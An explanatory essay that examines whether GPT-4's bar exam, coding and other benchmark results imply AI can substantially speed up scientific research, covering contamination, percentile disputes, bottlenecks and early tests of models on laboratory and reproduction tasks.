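# Does GPT-4-level performance on professional exams and coding tasks imply that AI can substantially speed up scientific research?

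## The claim made for GPT-4 and the steps it depends on

GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. It passed a simulated bar exam, did well on many other tests designed for people, and wrote working computer code. Within days, some scientists were saying that a system with these abilities could transform research. Others thought the test results showed very little about research. The dispute matters beyond GPT-4 because much stronger models have followed, and their makers also publish test scores.

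A language model is a statistical model of human language that predicts the next token (a word or character) from the text before it (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025, *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*). OpenAI trained GPT-4 on text from the internet and from licensed sources, then adjusted it using human feedback on its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives almost no other details about how the company built it.

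A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets developers compare models. HumanEval, a common coding benchmark, consists of short Python programming problems. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next action. Bran, Cox and colleagues built an agent named ChemCrow by connecting GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools (*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, 2024). ChemCrow planned and executed the synthesis of an insect repellent and of three organocatalysts, which are small organic molecules that speed up chemical reactions.

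### What people claimed in 2023

Two days after the release, a news story in *Nature* (2023) reported that researchers thought GPT-4's text, images and code had the potential to transform science. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (2023), the mathematician Terence Tao described giving GPT-4 the first few pages of a new mathematics paper and getting back half a dozen intelligent questions that an expert might ask at a talk. He thought the model could already offer "promising leads" to a working mathematician. He predicted that by 2026, AI combined with proof checkers, internet search and algebra software would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematics and in many other fields.

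Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, wrote in an article quoted by Semafor's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt to launch AI science moonshot* that science was about to become "in some ways unrecognizable". He also funded Future House, a nonprofit that planned an "AI scientist" able to sift through thousands of papers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt Bets AI Will Shake Up Scientific Research* (2023). A few weeks before GPT-4 came out, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that AI able to accelerate science was "perhaps more impactful than everything else". But that sentence was about artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems generally smarter than humans, and not about GPT-4.

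Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made the most developed argument for the claim in April 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that GPT-4 could not take over AI research but could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. Several researchers she knew had begun giving it simple tasks and said this made them meaningfully more productive. She argued that if this held generally, AI researchers would build the next model sooner, give it more of their work, and build the one after that sooner still. She acknowledged that her evidence was anecdotal, and her argument was about AI research, where much of the work happens on computers.

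Together, these arguments make a stronger case than the claim that a machine which passes exams can do science, because they don't require GPT-4 to do research alone. It only has to take over work that recurs in almost every project, such as searching papers, writing analysis code and drafting text, and do so cheaply for every researcher at once. Software built around the model covers some of its weaknesses, and people put the hours they save into the remaining work. In line with this, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that access to a language model would let US workers complete about 15 per cent of their tasks significantly faster at the same quality, and that software built on such models would raise the share to between 47 and 56 per cent.

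In the debate that Binz and colleagues assembled, the sceptics Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argued that a language model captures the distribution of word forms, not the information a reader takes from them. They expected science to gain more from small tools built and tested for particular jobs. In the *Nature* story, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni objected on practical grounds that the models' output contains too many invented facts for anyone to rely on it.

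### Four steps from a score to a discovery

The inference from GPT-4's scores to faster science has four steps, and it fails if any one of them fails:

1. The score shows a skill.
2. The skill carries over to research tasks.
3. Faster tasks make faster projects.
4. Faster projects bring more discoveries, or earlier ones.

*The score shows a skill.* This step could fail because of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. A model that has already seen the answer may only be repeating it. OpenAI found some exam questions in GPT-4's training data, rescored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. A harder problem is construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A bar exam works for law graduates partly because a person who can answer its questions can usually do many other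 things too, which can't be assumed of a language model. Binz and colleagues report that models that answered bar exam questions accurately still failed to multiply two four-digit numbers when asked directly, without writing code.

*The skill carries over to research tasks.* An exam question is short and has a known answer. A research task may take weeks, and often nobody knows what a right answer would look like. If checking a model's work takes as long as doing it, the researcher saves no time. Tao, though enthusiastic, warned that mathematics written by a language model often turned out to be nonsense, and that he had to read it line by line because his usual feel for a bad argument did not work on it. The estimates by Eloundou and colleagues are also evidence against a simple transfer. Occupations that rely on programming and writing were rated more exposed to language models, and those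 that rely on science and critical thinking less exposed. Human raters and GPT-4 made these judgements from task descriptions, not from measurements of people at work. Laboratory results are just as uneven. *From Text to Discovery* (Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 151 papers and concluded that language models do speed up research workflows, but it cites one result in which GPT-4 barely beat random guessing when predicting the electrical conductivity of inorganic materials.

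*Faster tasks make faster projects.* This step goes from a task speed-up, the factor by which AI shortens one kind of task, to a research speed-up, the factor by which a researcher, project or laboratory produces more research of equal quality in the same time. It can fail because of a bottleneck, a stage that limits the whole process because nobody can shorten it or replace it with more of another stage. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a simple example in which AI summarises papers instantly, but people must still pipette fluids into test tubes and wait for an ethics board.

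In *The Great Inflection*, a debate from spring 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu disagree about how much bottlenecks would limit the gains from AI much more capable than GPT-4. Clancy compares invention to an assembly line that runs at the speed of its slowest worker, though he grants that automating half the tasks could halve the time if the displaced workers moved to the other half. Besiroglu replies that a very large supply of cheap digital labour can raise output even when some tasks stay human. For GPT-4, the disagreement comes down to whether a researcher who saves an afternoon of coding can spend that time on the stage that is holding up the project. That is not always possible, because the stage may require a surgeon or a microscope.

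*Faster projects bring more discoveries.* The pace of discovery is how fast a field gains new results that hold up and that others build on. It can stay flat while the number of papers grows if the extra projects address easy questions, if more of their results are wrong, or if nobody has time to check and absorb them. Mathematicians have begun to face the last of these problems. In his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao described a shift from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance of them. Yisu (2026), in *AI × LEARNING*, a university newsletter, concluded from the lecture that the slow human work of verifying and understanding is now scarce. The gain from a faster project also depends on what would have happened without the AI. If three other laboratories were about to find the same thing, the project only brought the discovery forward by a few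 weeks.

### Where the time goes in one project

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether blocking a certain protein would slow scarring in a diseased liver. If it would, the protein is a drug target, a molecule that a future medicine could act on. The durations below are invented, and real ones could be far longer or shorter.

| Stage | What happens | Months | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
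| Reading | The team finds out what others know about the disease and its proteins | 2 | Reading and judging papers |
| Choosing a question | It ranks candidate proteins, picks one and designs a test | 1 | Judgement |
| Waiting to start | An ethics committee reviews the animal work; suppliers deliver mice and reagents | 4 | Other people's schedules |
| Experiments | The team switches off the gene in cells, then in mice, and repeats what failed | 14 | Biology, hands, equipment |
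| Coding and analysis | It processes images and gene data and runs the statistics | 4 | Programming and checking |
| Writing | It drafts the paper | 2 | Writing |
| Peer review | Referees read the paper and ask for more work | 6 | Referees, further experiments |
| Replication | A second laboratory repeats the main result | 9 | The same biology again |

The example project takes 42 months. A model that reads and writes text and code could help most directly with the reading, the choice of question, the analysis and the writing. These four stages take nine months in total, so the project would still take 33 months if they took no time at all. Researchers use later models in much this way. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) lists literature synthesis, coding, data analysis, simulation and experiment planning.

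That calculation leaves out two points in favour of the claim. First, choosing the question takes a month but determines how the team spends the next three years. A model that steered the laboratory away from a hopeless protein would save far more than a month, although a plausible but wrong suggestion could waste a year of mouse experiments. Second, the staff can start another project while the mice age, so a laboratory may produce more each year even though no single project finishes sooner.

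How researchers spend their time varies a good deal by field. In *do you spend more time doing practicals in the lab or doing writing?* (2014), the geneticist Bethany Dearlove recalled that she spent about two and a half years of her doctorate setting up experiments and collecting results, and three or four months writing up. She was often waiting for DNA sequencing or for a program to finish. Pearson Lab's *Time allocation in neuroscience research* (2016) reports a one-question survey, answered by about 95 people, in which data analysis came out as the most time-consuming research activity. A coding assistant can help more in neuroscience than in a field that waits on sequencing machines.

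Researchers also spend much of their working week on tasks other than research. In *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,357 professors at major American research universities. The professors expected to work about 50 hours a week, divided among research, teaching, fundraising and administration. In a 2016 *Nature* survey, reported by Chemistry World, the average researcher spent only 38 per cent of working time on research itself. Writing papers took 16 per cent, grant applications 10, administration and data storage 16, and teaching 20.

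A model whose strength is text may help most with papers, grants and administration, which together take 42 per cent of researchers' time, more than research itself does. If AI halved that share and researchers put all the time they saved into research, their research time would rise from 38 to 59 per cent of the week, an increase of a little over half. This calculation is optimistic, partly because grants are competitive and applicants who can write faster may use the time to write more applications.

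### How large a gain counts as substantial

"Substantial" has no agreed meaning in this debate, so we need to choose a threshold. A reasonable one is a sustained doubling of research speed. A laboratory would have to produce in five years what would otherwise have taken ten, at equal quality, and keep up that rate after making the easy savings. A gain of 10 to 20 per cent is worth having but modest. A small laboratory might get as much from one good hire, and an outsider would struggle to see the gain in the record of discoveries. A gain of 50 per cent would be valuable but still below the threshold.

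Few of the claims made in 2023 included a number. Michael Levitt, who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry, told Inside Higher Ed that ChatGPT could make anyone "30 percent smarter". That figure can't be converted into a research speed-up, but even if it meant 30 per cent more research, the gain would be much closer to modest than to substantial. At the other extreme, the "explosive growth" that Clancy and Besiroglu debated means an economy growing at least ten times as fast as over the past century, for a decade or more. Science could speed up substantially without the economy growing that fast.

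### GPT-4, its equals and its successors

People who argue about GPT-4 and science are often answering different questions:

- Could GPT-4 itself, as people could use it from March 2023, substantially speed up research?
- Could any GPT-4-level model do so, meaning any model that scores about as GPT-4 did at its release on professional exams and short coding problems?
- Did GPT-4's scores give good reason to expect that later models would?

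ChemCrow combined GPT-4 with 18 tools, which let it do chemistry that GPT-4 could not do alone, while the underlying model's exam results stayed the same. Two systems with the same exam scores can therefore differ widely in how useful they are to a chemist, which makes it hard to infer usefulness from the scores alone.

The case for looking ahead to later models rests more on a trend than on any one result. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing power. If performance rises that regularly, a reader in 2023 could reasonably ask how much better later models would do. OpenAI added that some abilities remained hard to predict, and a trend on short Python problems doesn't show how quickly models will improve at research.

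In September 2024, Tao compared working with an OpenAI model newer than GPT-4 to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), he had moved from cautious experiments to regular use. His 2023 forecast looks accurate for mathematics, but it was about the AI of 2026, so its success does not show that GPT-4 could have done the same work.

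In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), OpenAI set itself the goal of an automated AI researcher and said that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its own staff. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully after four to eight hours of work.

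## What GPT-4's exam and coding scores measured

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10 per cent of test-takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Later work has largely confirmed that GPT-4 passed, but not that it ranked so high. The coding scores drew less attention and were much more mixed. What these results imply about research depends on how the tests were run and scored, and on which abilities they measured.

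### How GPT-4 got 297 points out of 400

The Uniform Bar Exam takes twelve hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 points come from six essays, and the other 80 come from two performance tests. In each performance test, the candidate uses a file of documents and the law of an imaginary state to draft something a lawyer might write, such as a memo.

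*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-4's scores on all three parts of the exam. GPT-4 answered 75.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which converts to 157 points. Students average 68 per cent. On the written parts it averaged 4.2 marks out of 6, which gives 84 points for the essays and 56 for the performance tests. Its total was 297, while OpenAI's figure is 298. States set the pass mark between 260 and 273. ChatGPT, running an older model, got 213.

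Anyone with the answer key can check the multiple-choice result. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, ran those questions another 50 times and got 75.6 per cent. The written marks depend on the marker's judgement. Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed marking guide and first grade 30 practice essays blind, so that they agree on a standard. Two of the researchers who tested GPT-4 marked its answers themselves, guided by good answers that state bars had published. They tried to mark cautiously, and colleagues who saw a selection of the answers gave the same marks or higher. Human candidates get each essay question whole, but the researchers gave it to GPT-4 one part at a time, lightly reworded, because it then wrote more detailed answers.

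The wording of the instructions affected the multiple-choice score too. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9 per cent right. When he added worked examples and told it what kind of exam it was taking, it got 79.5 per cent of the same questions right. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among people taking the exam for the first time.

GPT-4 still passed, scoring 28 points above the most common pass mark of 270. Martínez accepts that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to change that.

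### From the 90th percentile to the 45th

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it depends on the group. The body that writes the Uniform Bar Exam does not publish percentiles. The researchers took theirs from a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, a similar exam on which a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. Martínez recalculated the percentile in stages.

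GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depends on which month's candidates it is compared with. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. People who have failed once tend to score lower, so the same score earns a higher percentile in February. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's percentile was lower, at about the 68th.

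Some July candidates are repeaters as well, about 23 per cent nationally. To remove them, Martínez had to estimate how first-time scores are distributed, because nobody publishes that distribution. He assumed a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Its mean is 287.6, twice the average first-time score on the multiple-choice half, since the examiners scale the written half to match. He worked out the spread from New York's pass rate, using the formula

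σ = (x − μ) / z

where σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the number of standard deviations from the mean at which the observed share of candidates fails. GPT-4's 298 points then come out at about the 62nd percentile, roughly 0.3 standard deviations above the mean.

Many first-time candidates fail and never practise law. If the question is how GPT-4 compares with qualified lawyers, they don't belong in the comparison either. By Martínez's estimate, 31 of every 100 first-time candidates score below 270. GPT-4 beat 62 of the 100, so it beat only 31 of the 69 who passed, which puts it at the 45th percentile. (The summary at the top of his paper gives the 48th, but his results and this arithmetic both give the 45th.)

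The fall is much steeper for the written half alone:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that they stood by the 90th percentile. They considered it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither point addresses the repeat test-takers in the February group. Higher essay marks would raise GPT-4's score without making the comparison fairer, and the July chart that Martínez used also predates the pandemic. Both sides agreed that the missing score distributions make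 any percentile uncertain. In the final version of their paper, Katz and colleagues report the result in points and leave the overall percentile out of the main text.

People also misreported some of the numbers when repeating them. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, gave GPT-4's 75 per cent on the multiple-choice half as its score for the whole exam. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* gave Martínez's 48th percentile as GPT-4's rank among first-time candidates, when it was the rank among those who had passed.

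GPT-4's separate results on the two halves of the exam are more relevant to research than its overall rank. Scientists rarely choose between four answers, one of which is certain to be right. Writing a reasoned argument from a pile of documents is closer to research, and on that half GPT-4 ranked well below most people who passed the exam. The written score is also less certain than the multiple-choice score because of how it was marked. If GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer on the written half, its rank on that half among first-time candidates would drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th.

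### Good on easy coding problems, poor on hard ones

OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on HumanEval and on problems from two websites, LeetCode and Codeforces. Programmers use LeetCode to practise for job interviews, and it sorts its problems by difficulty. Codeforces runs timed contests with new problems and rates contestants with a system similar to chess ratings.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
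| HumanEval | 48% | 67% |
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 (7%) |
| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

GPT-4 solved three-quarters of the easy LeetCode problems and almost none of the hard ones. Its Codeforces rating put it in the bottom 5 per cent of contestants. OpenAI calculated that rating by averaging the model's results on ten recent contests of about six problems each, with ten attempts allowed at every problem. The model solved nothing in about half of the simulated contests, and each of those counted as a rating of zero, which lowered the average. Its rating on its best single contest was about 1300.

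These problems are all short and precisely stated, and a program checks each answer. Much of the code that scientists write (reading a file, fitting a standard model, drawing a plot) is no harder than an easy LeetCode problem, so the 76 per cent score is relevant to their work. But a scientist's analysis script usually has no program to check it, and a wrong answer may look just like a right one.

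Later models scored far higher than GPT-4. In December 2024 OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2727 for its o3 model. In *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, a post on the Codeforces site, raoxj (2024) questioned how to interpret that number, because OpenAI had published so little about how it calculated such ratings.

### What happened at the training cut-off

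Nearly all of GPT-4's training data dates from before September 2021. Codeforces has published problems steadily since 2010, so anyone can compare GPT-4's results on problems from before and after the training cutoff. The programmer Horace He made this comparison soon after GPT-4's release, using 20 problems from the easiest category. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

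In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy coding problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published after 12 September. When they gave it only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest in which the problem had appeared. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link.

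These were small, informal tests. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues ran a much larger one in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), using Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code, as a rough measure of how often GPT-4 might have seen a solution. They then tested whether this count predicted GPT-4's success, allowing for how difficult people find the problem.

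GPT-4 did better on coding problems that were more popular on GitHub, but only for problems from before its training cut-off. This is stronger evidence of contamination than a fall in scores, which could happen because newer problems are harder. If GPT-4 did better on popular problems only because they tend to be easier, it should also do better on them after the cut-off. The test is imperfect because newer problems have had less time to spread on GitHub, which makes a link harder to detect, and because GPT-4's training included a small amount of later data. Still, contamination is the most natural explanation.

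OpenAI based its published Codeforces rating on recent contests, so the finding does not count against it. The poor rating is roughly what one would expect without memorised solutions. GPT-4 could still solve some new problems, though fewer than its results on old ones suggested. Microsoft researchers tested it on 100 LeetCode problems posted after October 2022, more than a year past the cut-off, and reported results at about the human level.

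### What a clean contamination check leaves open

Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the before-and-after test for the exams, because few exams publish so many dated questions. OpenAI instead searched the training data for the exam questions. It removed spaces and symbols from both the questions and the training text, then picked three random 50-character strings from each question. If any of the three appeared in the training text, it counted the question as contaminated.

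OpenAI's search found no match for the bar exam or LeetCode, but it flagged 39 per cent of the questions on the LSAT, the admission test for law schools. GPT-4 answered 64 per cent of the flagged LSAT questions correctly and 84 per cent of the rest. On the multiple-choice part of a school exam in English literature, it did better on the flagged questions, with 76 per cent correct against 60 per cent on the rest. A match therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was trained on the answer. OpenAI searched only for the text of the question, and a passage can circulate online without its answer key.

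This kind of search also misses a question if someone has changed its names and numbers. Another safeguard is a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks a file for AI developers to exclude from their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, has one in every file. Parts of BIG-bench ended up in GPT-4's training data anyway, and OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results. Roberts and colleagues point out that a canary works only if developers look for it and act on it.

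The written half of the bar exam used questions from July 2022, ten months after GPT-4's training data cut-off, which protects against contamination better than any search of the training data. GPT-4 was probably not trained on those questions, but it was almost certainly trained on many older ones, along with study guides and model answers. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. On this view, even an uncontaminated exam overstates how useful a model will be, because the training data contain much more practice material for exams than for the job.

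### An exam built for people

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that the exam lacks construct validity for a language model. A law graduate can't memorise every possible question, so passing takes some ability to reason about unfamiliar cases, which the graduate later uses at work. A language model has been trained on so much text that it has seen something similar to almost every question. It can therefore pass with shallower reasoning, and passing doesn't show that it could handle a new technology or a new court ruling. They also point out that the bar exam emphasises subject knowledge over practical skill, which favours a language model. Martínez similarly writes that GPT-4 in effect sits a closed-book exam with the book open.

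The performance tests partly answer this. They require candidates to ignore real-world law and use only the documents supplied. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do worse here than on the essays, because it might bring in cases and rules from its training. It mostly avoided that mistake and scored about the same as on the essays. It also correctly explained why a court could annul a marriage but could not divide the couple's property. Reading unfamiliar documents and reasoning within their limits is useful in research, but there were only two tasks, and the researchers graded the answers themselves.

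The objection also matters less for some kinds of research work than others. A model that recalls a lot but reasons shallowly could still explain a standard statistical method or summarise a paper from an unfamiliar field. It would be much less help in working out why an experiment gave an unexpected result.

In *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*, Wilkins quotes Katz as saying, "I don't even really care about the bar exam, per se". Katz saw the result as a vivid way to show a model doing some of the tasks that lawyers do. His critics would rather see those tasks tested directly. The same argument applies to science, where researchers have since built tests from research work.

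### Do exam scores predict research output in people?

Even for people, it is uncertain whether exam scores predict research ability. American universities have long used the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a general test of verbal, mathematical and writing skills, to choose PhD students. GPT-4 scored at about the 99th percentile on the verbal section, the 80th on the mathematical and the 54th on the writing.

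In *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (2017), Liane Moneta-Koehler and colleagues examined the records of 683 students at Vanderbilt University. GRE scores moderately predicted first-semester grades, but they did not predict which students would publish more papers as first author, finish sooner or win a fellowship. However, a 2001 review by Nathan Kuncel, Sarah Hezlett and Deniz Ones pooled many studies and found that GRE scores and research productivity tend to rise together, though not reliably in every setting.

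Any connection between test scores and research performance is harder to see in studies of admitted students, for two reasons. A university that selects partly on test scores admits students whose scores differ less than those of all applicants. It may also admit low scorers only when the rest of their application is excellent.

Long-term studies of very high scorers avoid part of this problem by starting before university. In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 people in the top 1 per cent for ability who had taken the mathematics part of the SAT, a university admission test, by the age of 13. More than 25 years later, those with higher early scores were more likely to hold a patent or to have published a scientific paper, even among people with the same level of degree.

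A test score can help predict whether a person will do research, especially over a wide range of scores and a long career. But those children grew up to learn laboratory techniques, choose problems and persist with them for years. Their scores helped predict which of them would publish, given that they could all do these things to some degree. GPT-4's scores don't establish that it has the same abilities. OpenAI itself noted that the model does not learn from experience, which doctoral students do regularly.

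### The best case for the scores

A stronger argument for taking the scores seriously, which doesn't depend on an analogy with people, is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. OpenAI listed 34 exam and coding results for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored higher on 26, the same on seven and lower on one. Three of the seven ties were on exams where both models got the top grade. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 on the bar exam could have guessed correctly that it was also better at chemistry, statistics and programming.

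The pattern extends beyond OpenAI's models. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single factor accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in benchmark scores across dozens of publicly available models. An exam score is therefore some evidence of general ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call human benchmarks "meaningless for bots".

The correlation between benchmark scores is a good reason to expect GPT-4 to be more useful to a scientist than GPT-3.5. It is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 would save the scientist time, because a model can be much better than its predecessor and still make too many mistakes to rely on. Most of the benchmarks also consist of short questions with known answers, so their scores may be correlated partly because they measure the ability to answer short questions.

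GPT-4's results were also far more uneven than a person's usually are. It reached the 99th percentile on the semifinal of a biology olympiad but scored only 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for pupils in tenth grade and below. Random guessing would also earn about 30, since the contest has 25 questions with five options each and gives six points for a right answer. A biologist who saw only the olympiad result might well have trusted GPT-4 with a calculation it would get wrong.

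### Questions to ask about a new score

These questions help in judging what a new score means for research:

1. What help did the model get? Instructions, worked examples, tools and repeated attempts can all raise a score.
2. Who marked the answers? An answer key or a checking program leaves less room for judgement than the testers' own reading.
3. If the result is a percentile, who is in the comparison group?
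4. How do the results break down by part and by difficulty? An average can hide a model that fails at everything hard.
5. Did the questions appear after the end of the model's training data? If not, how did the developer look for copies, and would that method catch a reworded question?
6. How close is the test to the work you have in mind? Consider the length of the task, whether anyone knows the right answer, and how long it would take you to find a mistake.
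7. Does the score show that the model is better than the last one, or that it is good enough to use?

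## Testing a model on research tasks

Giving a model a real research task and seeing how far it gets is a more direct test than an exam. Researchers began doing this with GPT-4 soon after its release, first in single demonstrations and later with large sets of tasks.

### GPT-4 in a chemistry laboratory

One of the best-known early attempts is Coscientist, a GPT-4-based agent that Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). GPT-4 did the planning and could give commands to search the web, run Python code, look up equipment manuals, or start an experiment.

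In the main test, Coscientist had to carry out two reactions, the Suzuki and the Sonogashira, which chemists routinely use to join molecules with the help of a palladium catalyst. GPT-4 searched for suitable conditions, picked the right ingredients from those available, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a robot that dispenses and heats liquids. The program contained a wrong command for the heater, which was new to GPT-4 because it came out after the model's training cut-off. GPT-4 consulted the manual and corrected the command. The robot then ran the program, and chemical analysis found the expected product in both mixtures.

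People chose the two reactions, stocked the plate with suitable ingredients and moved plates by hand. Boiko and colleagues write that "no human decision-making was involved" in the coupling reactions. That is fair for the steps between the request and the robot's program, but people had already decided what to try, which is the most important decision in research. In a separate puzzle, GPT-4 had to work out which coloured liquids were in which wells from the light they absorbed, and it succeeded only after a prompt to think about how colours absorb light.

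It is also easier to check whether a reaction worked when the chemistry is already known. The chemists knew which products to expect and compared the mixtures with pure samples of them. A chemist looking for a new reaction has no such sample, and most attempts fail for reasons that can't be found online. Coscientist's web search retrieved Wikipedia pages in about half of the cases, and those pages would help little with a reaction nobody has run.

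Another of the tests came closer to discovery. GPT-4 had up to 20 attempts to find the conditions that gave the highest yield, meaning the largest share of the possible product. Boiko and colleagues scored each attempt as

(yield − average yield) / (highest yield − average yield)

so that 1 is the best possible result and 0 is no better than choosing at random. GPT-4 did better than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment. But it ran no reactions here. The yields came from two published datasets that already covered every combination, so each attempt was a table lookup. Boiko and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4's training data included those tables, although they thought its first guesses would have been better if so.

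Coscientist showed that GPT-4, given tools, could turn a plain request into a working laboratory procedure. Boiko and colleagues did not measure whether it did this faster than a chemist would. According to *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI in catalysis, most work with language models in that field still consists of demonstrations on narrow tasks with a lot of human oversight.

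### Four research jobs in psychology

*ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in four roles. As a librarian, each model had to list influential papers on 25 topics in psychology. As an ethicist, it had to comment on invented study plans with statistical faults, such as stopping data collection as soon as the result became significant. Some plans stated the fault openly and others only hinted at it. As a data generator, it had to estimate how strongly pairs of words go together in its training text. Both models' estimates reproduced gender stereotypes that earlier studies had found in large bodies of writing.

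In the fourth role, the models had to predict results they could not have seen. Lehr and colleagues used a dataset that became public only after the models' training cut-off. It covers the explicit attitudes (self-reported) and implicit attitudes (inferred from reaction times) of 2.3 million people in 34 countries.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian: invented references among those given as real | 36.0% | 5.4% |
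| Ethicist: score when the fault was stated openly | 5.4 of 10 | 8.9 of 10 |
| Ethicist: score when the fault was only hinted at | 4.1 of 10 | 7.3 of 10 |
| Predictor: correlation with explicit attitudes to sexuality | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Predictor: correlation with implicit attitudes to sexuality | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Predictor: correlation with explicit attitudes to age | −0.01 | −0.40 |

GPT-4 did well only at predicting the pattern of explicit attitudes to sexuality, a subject with a large literature. It failed to predict implicit attitudes to sexuality, or either kind of attitude about age or about gender and science. Its predictions of implicit and explicit attitudes to sexuality were almost identical (a correlation of 0.95), although the real attitudes differ, so it seems to have given the familiar explicit pattern for both.

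This is a real weakness for research, which usually aims to find something that isn't already in the literature. However, the figures compare GPT-4 with the data, not with psychologists, who might also struggle to rank 34 countries by reaction times. The ethicist result also matters, because a model that catches most statistical faults before a study starts could save a laboratory months of wasted work.

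### Rerunning a published study

Demonstrations like these are hard to repeat with each new model. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests a model on the routine research task of running another team's code to reproduce the published numbers. This is often difficult even when the code and data are public, because software libraries change and instructions are incomplete.

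CORE-Bench covers 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a file of basic instructions. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run, and find particular results in the output, such as a model's accuracy after a given stage of training. It passes a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly. The best agent in 2024 used a GPT-4o model, which was newer than GPT-4, and passed 21 per cent of the hardest tasks.

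Fifteen months later, scores on the benchmark were close to the maximum. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted by the benchmark's own team in December 2025, reports results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. The model scored 42 per cent in the team's scaffold and 78 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The team checked the remaining failures by hand and found eight correct answers marked as wrong and one impossible task, which brought the score to 95 per cent.

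In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then tested whether such agents save people time. They ran a small randomised controlled trial, an experiment that randomly assigns people or tasks to work with or without the thing being tested. Five people tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, half the time with an agent running GPT-5.4 and half without any generative AI. Working without AI took 2.11 times as long. The true gap is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent needed no help once started.

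That is about a twofold task speed-up on real papers. But the five people co-wrote the study, and the only check on the reproduced results was a comparison with the papers. Reproducing old results is also a small part of most projects.
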